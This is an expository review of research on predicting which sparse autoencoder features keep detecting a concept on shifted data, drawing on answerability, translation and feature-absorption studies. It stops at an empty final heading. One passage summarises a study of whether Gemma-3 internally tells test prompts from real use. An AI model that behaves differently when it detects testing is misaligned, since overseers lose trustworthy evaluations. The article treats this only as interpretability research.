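# Predicting which sparse autoencoder features will transfer to new data

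## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and what predicting its transfer means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts people can name. Each part is a *feature*, an entry in a long dictionary, and it has a value for every input that is zero most of the time. Some features closely follow a recognisable concept. One has a high value on mentions of living rooms, another on words that begin with S. Researchers would like to use such features as detectors, for instance to watch a model for bias or deception. These detectors will eventually be applied to text unlike the text used to select them, where some features keep working and others stop. Predicting transfer means trying to tell beforehand which features will keep working, without labelled examples of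 the new text.

### From activations to features

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector, which later layers use. In Pythia-70m, a small open model, the vector has 512 entries. Reading the entries one at a time explains little. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their working explanation, called superposition, is that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept has its own direction in the space of activations and only a few concepts are present at once.

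An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, an encoder turns the activation vector $x$, of length $n$, into $M$ feature values, where $M$ is much larger than $n$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

A decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from those values:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

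Row $i$ of $W_{enc}$ determines when feature $i$ is active. Column $i$ of $W_{dec}$ is the feature's direction, which is what the feature adds to the reconstruction when active. The row and column can differ, and this difference matters for transfer. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the values to zero.

Training usually minimises a loss with two terms:

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

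The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other term penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction error. Bricken and colleagues used ReLU for $\sigma$, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the feature values. This penalty reduces the number of active features, but as a side effect it also shrinks their values.

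Two newer designs avoid this problem. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs and sets the rest to zero. This sets the sparsity exactly, so the main loss is just the reconstruction error. JumpReLU, proposed by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, gives each feature its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. Encoder outputs above the threshold pass through unchanged, and those below it become zero. The penalty is L0, the number of active features. This number does not change smoothly as a threshold moves, so it provides no gradient for training. Training therefore uses an approximate gradient that acts only on outputs close to the threshold.

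The choice between JumpReLU and TopK can affect which features are active on unfamiliar text. In a JumpReLU SAE, whether a feature is active depends on its own encoder row, bias and threshold. In a TopK SAE, it also depends on how large the feature's output is compared with the others. A feature can therefore drop to zero on a new kind of text because $k$ other features have larger outputs there, even if its own output is unchanged.

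Neither loss refers to any human concept or to text outside the training distribution. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) states that the reconstruction objective does not explicitly guarantee how features behave on data outside that distribution. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given feature transfers.

### Choosing a feature for a concept

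Suppose somebody wants to detect whether an English sentence contains the phrase "living room". They collect labelled sentences, run the model on each, take the activation vector at the last token and pass it through the SAE. A large SAE may have 131,000 features, so they need a cheap filter. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, rank the features by how far their mean values differ between the two classes:

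$$\Delta_i = \left|\; \frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{j \in T_1} f_i(x_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{j \in T_0} f_i(x_j) \;\right|$$

Here $T_1$ is the set of positive examples and $T_0$ the set of negative ones. The filter is crude because the difference grows with a feature's scale, so a feature with large, erratic values can outrank one with small, reliable values.

A *one-feature probe* gives a fairer comparison among the features that survive the filter. This classifier estimates the probability of a positive label as $\text{sigmoid}(w f_i + b)$, with the scale $w$ and offset $b$ fitted to the labels. Gao and colleagues fitted such a probe to every feature for each of 61 classification tasks and recorded the best one for each task, though they used the encoder output from before the TopK step.

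Probes are scored by accuracy or AUC. Accuracy is the share of examples classified correctly. AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For a one-feature probe, AUC depends only on how the feature ranks the examples and on the sign of the fitted $w$.

On new data, a feature may still rank the examples perfectly while all its values have shifted, so that the old threshold is wrong and accuracy drops sharply. A few new labels would be enough to correct the threshold. But if the feature has stopped responding to the concept, no threshold will work. Accuracy alone doesn't show which of these failures occurred.

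SAE features are usually compared with a *dense probe*, a linear classifier trained on the full activation vector. The probe has far more parameters to fit, and it shows how much information about the concept a linear classifier can extract. SAE features can score well below it even on familiar data. On Imagenette, a small set of photographs, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports an F1 score of about 0.998 for a linear classifier on the original representation. (F1 combines precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, with recall, the share of actual positives that are found.) The best combinations of SAE features reached 0.897 with TopK and 0.752 with ReLU, although the paper warns that the methods did not get equal supervision.

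### Transfer, and two questions that resemble it

The *source data* are the data used to select a feature. The *target data* are the differently distributed data on which the feature must later work. *Transfer* means that the feature still detects its concept on the target data.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a living-room feature that failed to transfer from English to French. Its AUC was 0.99 on English sentences but fell to 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French. They then had a language model translate the phrase "living room" into 15 languages. The feature was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. A description such as "mentions of living rooms" would have been accurate for everything in the source data.

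Translation is an example of *covariate shift*, because it changes the inputs but not the labelling rule. A French sentence about a living room is still about a living room. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) contrasts this with semantic shift, in which the relation between inputs and labels changes. Under semantic shift, a drop in a feature's score is weak evidence against the feature, because even a perfect detector of the old concept would score lower. Most of what follows concerns covariate shift or something close to it.

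A low false-positive rate on new data is not enough to show that a feature transfers. A feature that is zero on every unfamiliar input has no false positives, but its AUC on those inputs is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

Transfer in this sense holds the model and the SAE fixed and changes the text. Much related work changes something else, and some of it also uses the word "transfer". Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, keep the model and the text and retrain the SAE from different random seeds. They count a feature as reappearing if another SAE contains a decoder direction whose cosine similarity with it is at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, go on to predict reappearance from six easily computed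 statistics of a single training run. This gives each feature a score in advance, which is also what predicting transfer requires. But the score predicts a match between two dictionaries, and the experiments don't test features against a labelled concept on new text. A feature could reappear in every training run and still fail to transfer, as when a feature for the English phrase "living room" is always zero on French text.

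The remaining variation is to keep the SAE and change the model underneath it, by fine-tuning (further training on new material) or compression. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) uses "transferability" in this sense. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) in effect study the same kind of transfer in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, where they delete up to half of a model's weights and ask whether the old SAE is still valid. They warn that an aggregate reconstruction score of 0.99 is possible even when 5% of the features behave incorrectly, if the others compensate. The same warning applies to new text, so an SAE that reconstructs the target data well may still fail on the one feature somebody plans to rely on.

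### The prediction problem

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, ended their experiments with a call for quantitative methods to predict which features generalise, having found that the standard search on source data can pass over good features that exist. One can state the task fairly exactly. Fix a concept, a source dataset, a target dataset and a set of candidate features. Let $t_i$ be the AUC of feature $i$ on the target data. An *advance predictor* assigns each candidate a score $s_i$ without using any target labels, and the hope is that high $s_i$ goes with high $t_i$. It may draw on:

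- labels on the source data, which give the simplest predictor of all, the source AUC;
- labels from several source domains, so that one can look for features that work in all of them;
- target inputs without their labels, which show how often and how strongly each feature is active there;
- the weights of the SAE, which require no data.

A written description of the feature also qualifies, if whoever writes it has not seen the target labels. The labels are used only afterwards, to score the predictor.

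One useful metric is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the $s_i$ with the order of the $t_i$. It is 1 when the orders agree, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Another is the selection loss, which is the best target AUC among the candidates minus the target AUC of the feature with the highest score. Someone who intends to deploy a single feature cares mainly about the selection loss.

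An invented example shows why one needs both. Five features compete to detect a concept, and the predictor is simply the source AUC.

| Feature (invented) | Source AUC | Target AUC | Source rank | Target rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.58 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 0.88 | 0.85 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 0.85 | 0.55 | 5 | 5 |

The differences in rank are 2, 1, 1, 2 and 0, and their squares add up to 10. With five features, Spearman's correlation is

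$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 10}{5 \times (5^2 - 1)} = 0.5$$

Choosing by source AUC means choosing A, with a target AUC of 0.60, when B would have given 0.91, so the selection loss is 0.31. A feature drawn at random from the five would have had a target AUC of about 0.70 on average. In this instance, choosing by source AUC therefore does worse than choosing at random, even though its correlation makes it look like a moderately useful predictor.

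The correlation could be due to chance. Five features have 120 possible orderings, and 27 of them give a correlation of 0.5 or more, so a worthless predictor would do this well more than one time in five. The correlation also depends on which features are in the table. Adding five irrelevant features, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.54 on both datasets, raises it to about 0.82 on average, but A still has the highest source AUC and is still the one chosen. A predictor can get a high correlation by separating relevant features from irrelevant ones, which can already be done with the source labels. Ranking the features that all look good is harder.

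Differences among those can be small enough to be noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) reran standard probing benchmarks on a single unchanged SAE with new random seeds. For probes restricted to one feature, two runs of the older benchmark, which averages over five datasets, had to differ by 0.035 in accuracy for the difference to be reliable. With 113 datasets, the threshold was 0.004. These thresholds apply to averages for a whole SAE, so they can't be used directly as error bars for one feature. But a lead of 0.03 on a single dataset, like A's lead over B, is probably weak evidence of a real difference.

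### Gaps that the source data do not reveal

Feature A's AUC fell by 0.35 even though the model and the SAE did not change. One possible cause is that the feature never covered the whole concept, and the source data contained few of the cases it misses. Two known behaviors of SAEs produce such features.

*Feature splitting* is the milder problem. A concept that has one feature in a small SAE, such as "math", may have several narrower ones in a larger SAE, such as "algebra" and "geometry". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a spelling example in Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. One feature was active on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". To detect such splits, they add features to a probe one at a time and treat a pair as a split if the second feature raises the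 F1 score by more than 0.03. If the source text were ordinary lowercase prose, the lowercase feature would seem to detect words beginning with L very well, but it would miss nearly all of them in headlines set in capitals.

*Feature absorption* is harder to spot, because the missing cases follow no rule a person would guess. The same SAE collection contains a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" (F1 of 0.81). It is active on most tokens that begin with S but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word is active instead.

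The sparsity pressure explains why. The word "short" always starts with S, so describing it fully would take two active features. The SAE can use only one if it adds the "starts with S" direction to the decoder column of the "short" feature and switches the general "starts with S" feature off for that word. Reconstruction is just as good, and one fewer feature is active. Chanin and colleagues checked that this had happened. The "short" feature points only about a fifth as strongly along the "starts with S" direction as the general feature does, but its value on this word is about five times as large, so its contribution is similar. Setting the "short" feature to zero had a large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature before zeroing it.

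They also reproduced absorption in a toy setting with four known directions. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one occurred only in the presence of another, the SAE's feature for the more general one kept a perfect decoder direction, but its encoder failed to activate it whenever the specific one was present, even though the general one was present too.

This may barely lower a feature's source score. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, describes a "starts with S" feature that might be active on 95% of the relevant tokens and miss an arbitrary 5%. If it is never active on other words, its AUC is 0.95 plus half of 0.05 for the ties, or 0.975. In target text where the absorbed words make up 60% of the words beginning with S, its AUC is 0.40 plus half of 0.60, or 0.70. The AUC falls only because the mix of words has changed. Another feature with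 the same source AUC might transfer well because the words it misses are rare in the target text.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. But they measured it on first-letter spelling, where the hierarchy of concepts is unusually tidy. It is much less clear how often absorption is the cause when a feature for an abstract concept fails on new data. Heindrich and colleagues hypothesize that splitting contributed to the failures they saw.

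Measuring absorption this way requires labels and a dense probe for the concept, so it can find the cases a feature misses only if someone has already labelled them. In toy experiments, absorption left a feature's encoder row and decoder column misaligned, so it might be possible to detect absorption from the weights alone. Chanin and colleagues propose this check as future work, but caution that the two may differ for other reasons.

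## Accuracy on the source data in the answerability experiments

By default, people use source accuracy to predict which features will transfer. They rank the features on the labelled data they have, take the best one and hope it works elsewhere. Heindrich and colleagues tested how well this works for *answerability*, a model's ability to recognise whether it can answer a question. They deliberately chose an abstract concept. Earlier transfer tests had mostly translated the text into other languages, whereas judging whether a question about a passage, an equation or a film star can be answered takes different knowledge each time.

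### Five datasets for one concept

Heindrich and colleagues studied the instruction-tuned Gemma 2, using features from its widest Gemma Scope SAEs, which have about 131,000 features each, at layers 20 and 31. Their source data was 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of short passages with questions about them, half of them unanswerable. They recorded each feature's value at the last token of the prompt and searched for predictive features with five-fold cross-validation, fitting a one-feature probe on four fifths of the examples, scoring it on the remaining fifth, and rotating until every fifth had served as the test. They then fitted a final scale and offset for the best features and applied these probes to 1,800 other SQuAD examples and to four target datasets.

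| Target dataset | Examples | What makes an item unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| IDK | 484 | The passage lacks the answer, as in SQuAD |
| BoolQ | 2,000 | The yes/no question belongs to a different passage |
| Equations | 2,000 | The last equation contains a variable with no given value |
| Celebrities | 600 | The name is a random combination of common names, so there is no famous person to know about |

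One answerable equation item is to compute n / v given n = 53 and v = 90. An unanswerable one is to compute n * t given n = 17 and u = 38, with no value for t.

For comparison, the researchers trained dense probes on the same source data, repeating the training on ten random samples to measure how much the results varied. In their main results, they read each SAE feature before the JumpReLU step, which makes a one-feature probe a linear classifier on the activation vector. The feature's encoder row fixes the classifier's direction, and the labels determine only its scale and threshold. A dense probe can use any direction, including that one. Apart from overfitting, it should therefore do at least as well as any single feature on the source data, though this isn't guaranteed on target data.

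The search also finds more useful features when it reads them before JumpReLU than after, when many are zero on these prompts. Heindrich and colleagues still found some features that transferred well when read after JumpReLU, and the overall pattern stayed the same.

### What the source ranking was worth

On SQuAD at layer 31, the best features reached an accuracy of about 0.8 and the dense probes about 0.9. Results on the target data varied widely. Several of the selected features did well on the equation data, as did the dense probe. A few matched the dense probe on IDK, and a few did well on the celebrity data, where the dense probe did badly. The features did poorly on BoolQ. The abstract of the workshop version gives the range of transfer as "almost random to outperforming residual stream probes" (the dense probes). In a report to the project's funders, Heindrich writes that no feature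 reliably beat the dense probe on all the target data.

Transfer was generally worse at layer 20. The equations, which had looked easy at layer 31, became considerably harder. All but one of the selected features were close to chance on the celebrities.

Yet layer 20 did contain features that could sort the celebrity items. When Heindrich and colleagues ran the search on each dataset separately, they found a feature with an accuracy above 0.80 every time. Chance can't explain this, because the best of 131,000 useless features would reach only about 0.60 on 600 balanced examples, even with a threshold fitted to those examples. The SQuAD search had selected different features, and at layer 20 a typical one was roughly 0.3 less accurate on the celebrity items than the best available feature. Some of that gap may come from the thresholds, which were fitted to celebrity labels for the best feature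 and to SQuAD labels for the selected ones.

Ranking features by SQuAD accuracy gave some guidance about which would transfer, but mostly at the very top. At layer 31, the three features with the highest SQuAD accuracy also transferred better than the other top features. In the other settings, only the first-ranked feature had this advantage. Someone who has only source labels and must choose a single feature would probably do better with the top-ranked one than with a random pick from the top ten or so.

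Heindrich and colleagues also repeated the search with 2,000 BoolQ examples as the source. Many results became considerably worse, and they varied too much to support conclusions about rank. They suspect the data is the cause. BoolQ's unanswerable items combine a passage with a question from a similar item, so a feature can separate the two classes by detecting a mismatch between question and passage, which is only one way for a question to be unanswerable.

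The paper does not measure the correlation between source and target accuracy. It also does not fit a predictor, and its figures show only features that already scored well on the source data. Irrelevant features would inflate a correlation computed over the whole dictionary.

### Whether there was a general feature to find

Heindrich and colleagues conclude that the standard search can fail even when good features are available. This is true for each dataset taken alone, but it is less clear that any one feature detects answerability in general, because the five datasets define it differently.

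A SQuAD question is answerable if the passage contains the answer, but the passages in the celebrity data never contain it. In one item, the user mentions having seen an article about Gerard Butler and asks whether the model knows his age. This item is labeled answerable because Butler is famous, while the same item about Tania Scott, an invented person, is labeled unanswerable. A detector that perfectly identified whether the passage contains the answer would label both unanswerable and score 50% on a balanced set.

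BoolQ creates the opposite problem. One of its unanswerable items pairs a passage about the Discover credit card with a question about whether pasilla and poblano chiles are the same. A model may well know the answer without any passage, so a detector of "the model knows the answer" could correctly detect that knowledge but misclassify the item as answerable.

The shift from SQuAD to these datasets is partly a change in meaning, so a low score on the celebrity dataset is weak evidence that a feature no longer represents its original concept. IDK is the fairest test of transfer in the narrow sense because its questions imitate SQuAD's. A few of the selected features matched the dense probe on IDK.

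The good features found on each dataset may have a similar explanation. Heindrich and colleagues suggest that the model has special features for knowledge about celebrities, which the SQuAD search would miss. Such a feature could separate Butler from Scott by tracking fame, but there would be no reason to expect it to rank highly on SQuAD, and it would hardly count as an answerability feature. The experiments don't settle whether Gemma 2 has a general answerability feature that the search missed or only several narrow ones. Heindrich and colleagues blame unsuitable SAE training objectives together with feature splitting, which fits the narrow features better. If there are only narrow features, source accuracy could not identify the right one for the celebrities. A useful predictor would need some information about the target data, even if only its unlabelled inputs.

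### Combinations, similarity to the dense probe and reworded prompts

If each feature covers one part of the concept, several together might cover more of it. There are too many combinations of 131,000 features to test them all, so Heindrich and colleagues built groups of up to five features step by step. To find groups of size $k$, they tried adding each of the 500 best single features to each of the 50 best groups of size $k-1$, which gives up to 25,000 candidates per step.

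Accuracy on SQuAD rose with the size of the group. Accuracy on the target data did not rise above that of the best single feature, and in some cases it fell. This is a demanding comparison, because identifying the best single feature on the target data requires target labels. Still, the result makes sense. The search adds a feature only if it improves accuracy on SQuAD, so larger groups mostly fit SQuAD more closely, and nothing in the search favors features for famous people or undefined variables.

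Another possible predictor is how closely a feature's direction matches that of a dense probe. Heindrich and colleagues measured this with the cosine similarity between the feature's encoder row and the dense probe's weights. These similarities were low, though higher than those between SAE features, but the best feature was the one most similar to the dense probes. Larger groups of features were more similar to the probes, which Heindrich and colleagues take as weak evidence that a dense probe learns a specialised direction made up of several more general ones.

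The best feature was also the most similar to the dense probe, but this is weak evidence that similarity predicts transfer. The dense probe learned its weights from the same SQuAD labels, so similarity to it is largely another measure of fit to the source data. The dense probes are also a poor standard for transfer. Probes trained on different samples of SQuAD had very similar directions, yet their accuracy on the target datasets varied strongly. A modest difference in two features' cosine similarity to a probe is therefore unlikely to show which feature will transfer better.

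*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) provides similar evidence for another concept. It examines whether Gemma-3-1B-Instruct internally distinguishes test prompts from prompts typical of real use. A dense probe could tell the two apart, but no SAE feature had an absolute cosine above 0.20 with the probe's direction. The closest features were not reliably about testing. The third closest on the test side, with a cosine of 0.184, corresponded to digits and capital letters, and the closest on the real-use side corresponded to fragments of multilingual text and Unicode. Ranking features by their difference in mean activation did no better, since most of the top features reflected formatting. One of them averaged 23.1 on test prompts and 15.9 on the others, but corresponded to unused vocabulary entries. Such features could separate the two kinds of prompt in one dataset but fail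 on prompts formatted differently.

Rewording the prompt is an easy way to look for this kind of fragility, because the existing labels stay valid. Heindrich and colleagues wrote five new versions of the SQuAD instruction. One replaces "Given the following passage and question" with "Please read this passage and respond to the query that follows", and another calls the passage an excerpt and the question an inquiry. Neither the selected features nor the dense probe was sensitive to the changes.

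This result is reassuring about wording but almost useless for predicting transfer. All the features passed the test, including those that later failed on other datasets, so it can't rank them. All five versions keep the same passages and questions, in the same order and with the question last. They also keep SQuAD's way of making a question unanswerable, which is what changes in the celebrity and equation data. A harsher rewording test might separate the features, but it would have to alter something the features depend on.

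### How a feature can score well for the wrong reason

An accuracy of 0.8 on SQuAD is far too high to be sampling luck, but it doesn't show that the SAE learned answerability. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with versions in which core components keep their random starting values throughout training. When a single feature was chosen for each concept by its difference in mean value, the partly random SAEs were about as accurate as the trained ones at every sparsity level tested. The comparison used both a TopK variant and JumpReLU SAEs, the type in Gemma Scope.

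They attribute this to the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Such a correlation can be real on the source data and survive cross-validation, because the direction does separate the two classes there, but it may do so through topic, sentence length or anything else that happens to differ between them. Source accuracy does not distinguish such a feature from one that tracks the concept itself. This does not show that the accidental features also transfer worse, though it would be surprising if they did not.

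The sparsity penalty may also bias which features an autoencoder learns. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* gives a simplified mathematical analysis in which the penalty favours simple, stable signals that accompany a behaviour over the varied activity that makes up the behaviour. If reasoning text often contains certain stock phrases, the penalty favours a feature for the phrases over one for the reasoning. The paper proposes checking a suspected reasoning feature by inserting such cue words into text and by having a language model construct counterexamples. A similar check for answerability would be stricter than changing "passage" to "excerpt", and it would still need no target data.

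*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) offers a different explanation, based on new combinations of familiar concepts, that applies even to features that track the right concept. In its toy example, the source data contain concepts 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. When a model represents more concepts than its activation vector has entries, different combinations can produce the same vector. A linear rule may then be correct on every combination in the source data and wrong on the missing one. Dense probes have this weakness, and so do SAE features, because an SAE's encoder applies a linear rule followed by a threshold. In the toy example, even an SAE trained with full knowledge of the true concepts fails to reconstruct the missing combination.

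The authors favour sparse coding as a remedy. It searches separately for a small set of concepts to explain each input, instead of passing every input through one fixed encoder, and in the toy example it recovers all the concepts. They offer their account as one possible reason for the weak transfer that Kantamneni and colleagues found. It would also fit the answerability results, where the target data combine questions with equations and film stars, but nobody has shown that this caused the failure in Gemma 2. If it did, no amount of extra SQuAD data would expose the problem, because SQuAD does not contain those combinations.

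### Later tests of answerability

Heindrich and colleagues could not easily extend their test to other models. They tried some SAEs for Llama 3 and found no feature that detected answerability well enough even on the source data. In the smaller Gemma 2 2B and in the base models, which have had no instruction tuning, the best features reached only about 0.70. Heindrich mentions similar inconsistency among features for cybersecurity, sycophancy and bias, but gives no figures. SAE features do sometimes transfer well. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues report in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* that features from Gemma 2 SAEs generalised to toxicity detection in other languages without further training. However, toxicity is arguably a more uniform concept than answerability. They also tested classifiers built on SAE features, so we cannot tell from their result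 whether source accuracy would have picked out the best single feature.

*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2026) is the fullest follow-up on answerability. Using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT, they trained dense classifiers on each of four datasets and applied them to the other three, but they tested no SAE features. All four datasets consist of passages with questions, so the meaning of "answerable" changes much less than it did between SQuAD and the celebrities. The table gives the classifiers' macro F1 scores in percent, which average the F1 for answerable and unanswerable questions. The "others" columns give the mean over the three datasets the classifier was not trained on.

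| Source dataset | Llama 3, source | Llama 3, others | Gemma 3, source | Gemma 3, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 83.6 | 67.5 | 85.9 | 72.1 |
| RepLiQA | 98.1 | 69.6 | 98.0 | 65.1 |
| Natural Questions | 81.4 | 77.7 | 83.2 | 80.3 |
| MuSiQue | 83.0 | 48.8 | 83.8 | 56.9 |

In both models, the classifier with the lowest source score transferred best. The one trained on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, had a slightly higher source score and transferred worst. The averages cover different target datasets, but the difference also appears on a shared target. On SQuAD, the Llama 3 classifier trained on Natural Questions scored 72.4 and the one trained on MuSiQue scored 44.3. A score of 83 on one dataset is therefore a poor predictor of the score on another. These results compare training sets rather than candidate features from the same training set, so they bear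 only indirectly on choosing features.

Lavi and colleagues then tried choosing a direction by its effect on the model instead of by its accuracy. At each layer, and at each of several token positions just before the model's reply, they subtracted the mean activation vector for answerable questions from the mean for unanswerable ones. They added each resulting direction to the model's activations on $K$ held-out source examples and measured how strongly this pushed the model towards replying "unanswerable":

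$$\psi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability, after the addition, that the model's next token is the first token of "unanswerable". They kept the direction with the highest $\psi$ and scored each input by its projection onto that direction.

This direction did slightly worse than the dense classifier on its source data but transferred much better to unfamiliar datasets. The share of unanswerable questions it detected fell by an average of 7.4 percentage points, compared with 30.2 for the classifier. The exception was MuSiQue as the target, where the classifier had the higher F1.

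Much of the remaining error came from the threshold. With Llama 3, the direction derived from SQuAD detected 97.9% of MuSiQue's unanswerable questions, but its F1 was only 48.6 because it also labelled nearly all the answerable ones unanswerable. When Lavi and colleagues reset the threshold using labelled MuSiQue examples, the F1 rose to 77.0. The SQuAD direction was therefore already ranking the questions about as well as the direction derived from MuSiQue itself, which scored 77.1.

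This makes the original SAE results somewhat harder to interpret, because Heindrich and colleagues reported accuracy with thresholds fitted to the source data. A feature with accuracy near 0.5 on the celebrities may only have needed a new threshold. If many of the failures were of this kind, source accuracy might predict a feature's target AUC noticeably better than it predicted target accuracy. Even after recalibration, however, the directions reached an F1 of only about 60 on CREPE, a set of questions that rest on false assumptions.

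The score $\psi$ is an advance predictor because it needs no target labels. It may not explain the better transfer, though, because the method also builds its directions differently from the classifier. It subtracts means instead of fitting weights to the labels, and the difference in means might have transferred well however the layer and position were chosen. The same test could also be run on SAE features, by adding each feature's decoder direction to the activations, ranking the features by $\psi$, and comparing that ranking with the one from source accuracy on the same target datasets.

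## Judging transfer from a feature's description

A person or a language model can try to predict whether a feature will transfer by reading what it responds to and judging whether it should still work after the shift. This might help distinguish a feature that tracks a concept from one that tracks something that happens to vary with it, which accuracy on the source data does not do. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated machine-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82 but was active mainly on punctuation. In their dataset, machine-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop and human ones in a space. Even without labelled examples of new text, a reader could suspect that such a feature will do badly there.

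### How descriptions are written and scored

An SAE with 131,000 features has too many to describe by hand, so language models write most of the descriptions. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out the usual procedure. Researchers sample a few documents from across a feature's range of activation values, and a language model summarises the feature in ten to twenty tokens. To test the description, a model uses it alone to predict which tokens in another text activate the feature. Detection scoring is a coarser check, in which the model predicts only whether any token in a passage activates the feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), describing and scoring 540 features cost about $50, including $45 for scoring. Neuronpedia, a public website, has descriptions for many open SAEs, including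 Gemma Scope.

A high score for a feature's description shows that the description fits text similar to the text it was based on, which is not evidence that the feature will transfer. A low score is hard to interpret because, as *DECODE* (2026) points out, there is no true description to compare with, and the score also depends on how well the SAE has decomposed the activations.

Published descriptions can also be much too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples from Neuronpedia. One description says a feature covers web development instructions, but texts written to fit it did not activate the feature, which concerns the programming language Dart. Another refers to third-person singular verbs, but the actual trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. Anyone who trusted that description would expect the feature to work on almost any English text. *SAGE* (2025) proposes replacing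 the single attempt at a description with an agent that forms several hypotheses about a feature, tests them on the SAE and revises them. That should make descriptions more accurate, but predicting transfer requires more than accuracy on familiar text.

### Pruning features by their descriptions

Kantamneni and colleagues used descriptions to find out why SAE probes transfer badly. They had eight tasks with shifted test data:

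- Three tasks ask whether a sentence contains a fixed phrase ("living room", "social security" or "control group"), and the shift is a change of language.
- Three ask whether a historical figure is male, American or a politician. The shifted versions alter the form of the names or use cartoon characters instead.
- Two test grammaticality and logical entailment, and their shifted versions come from GLUE-X, an existing collection of harder test sets.

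They trained the probes on activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 300 shifted examples per task. Elsewhere in the paper they used validation data to choose the kind of probe, but here the validation data came from a different distribution than the test data. So they compared one SAE probe with one dense probe, fitted by logistic regression. The dense probe transferred better overall.

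SAE probes might transfer poorly because they rely on features that reflect accidental patterns in the source data, or because their features are relevant but stop working after the shift. Feature descriptions should help in the first case, because a reader can spot the irrelevant features and remove them.

To test this, they took three tasks on which the SAE probe had done poorly. For each task, they selected the eight features whose mean values differed most between the two classes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the features, and OpenAI's o1 ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task. They told o1 to move down any that looked spurious given the shift. They then trained probes on the top-ranked feature alone, on the top two, and so on up to all eight.

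Pruning from eight features to one raised the AUC on the shifted data by 0.024 for the living-room task and by 0.052 for logical entailment. The main text lists an increase of 0.077 for the politician task, but this should almost certainly be a decrease. According to the next sentence, that task needs all eight features, and the appendix lists it as the one where pruning failed. So pruning helped slightly on two tasks and probably hurt the third more than it helped either of the others.

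The appendix also gives o1's ranking of the eight living-room features and each feature's AUC. This is one of the few places where readers can check a description-based ranking against transfer. The descriptions below are shortened.

| Description | o1's rank | English AUC | French AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlors | 1 | 1.00 | 0.640 |
| Indoor locations, times of day | 2 | 0.870 | 0.618 |
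| Rooms and enclosed spaces | 3 | 0.690 | 0.474 |
| Parts of a house | 4 | 0.752 | 0.621 |
| Places and attractions, travel | 5 | 0.670 | 0.453 |
| Numbers, dates, measurements | 6 | 0.747 | 0.540 |
| Technical terms, computer systems | 7 | 0.922 | 0.451 |
| Laboratory equipment and materials | 8 | 0.732 | 0.648 |

Kantamneni and colleagues observe that o1's ranking roughly follows the French AUC, except for the laboratory feature. Including that feature lowers Spearman's correlation between o1's ranking and the French results from 0.75 for the first seven features to 0.17 for all eight. Ranking by English AUC gives 0.21. With so few features, 0.17 and 0.21 can't be distinguished from zero or from each other.

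In one case, the description was a better guide to transfer than the source data. The computer-systems feature had the second-highest English AUC, but o1 ranked it seventh based on its description, and it was useless in French. Nobody knows why the laboratory feature did best despite its description. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the description may be poor or that the feature picks up some quirk of the French test set.

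Both rankings put the living-room feature first, so both have a selection loss of only 0.008, well within the noise for 300 test examples. But the best of the eight features reached only 0.648, so no ranking of them could have produced a good French detector. The features came from a search on English sentences, which could easily have missed a feature for the French phrase or for both languages.

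### What the living-room description left out

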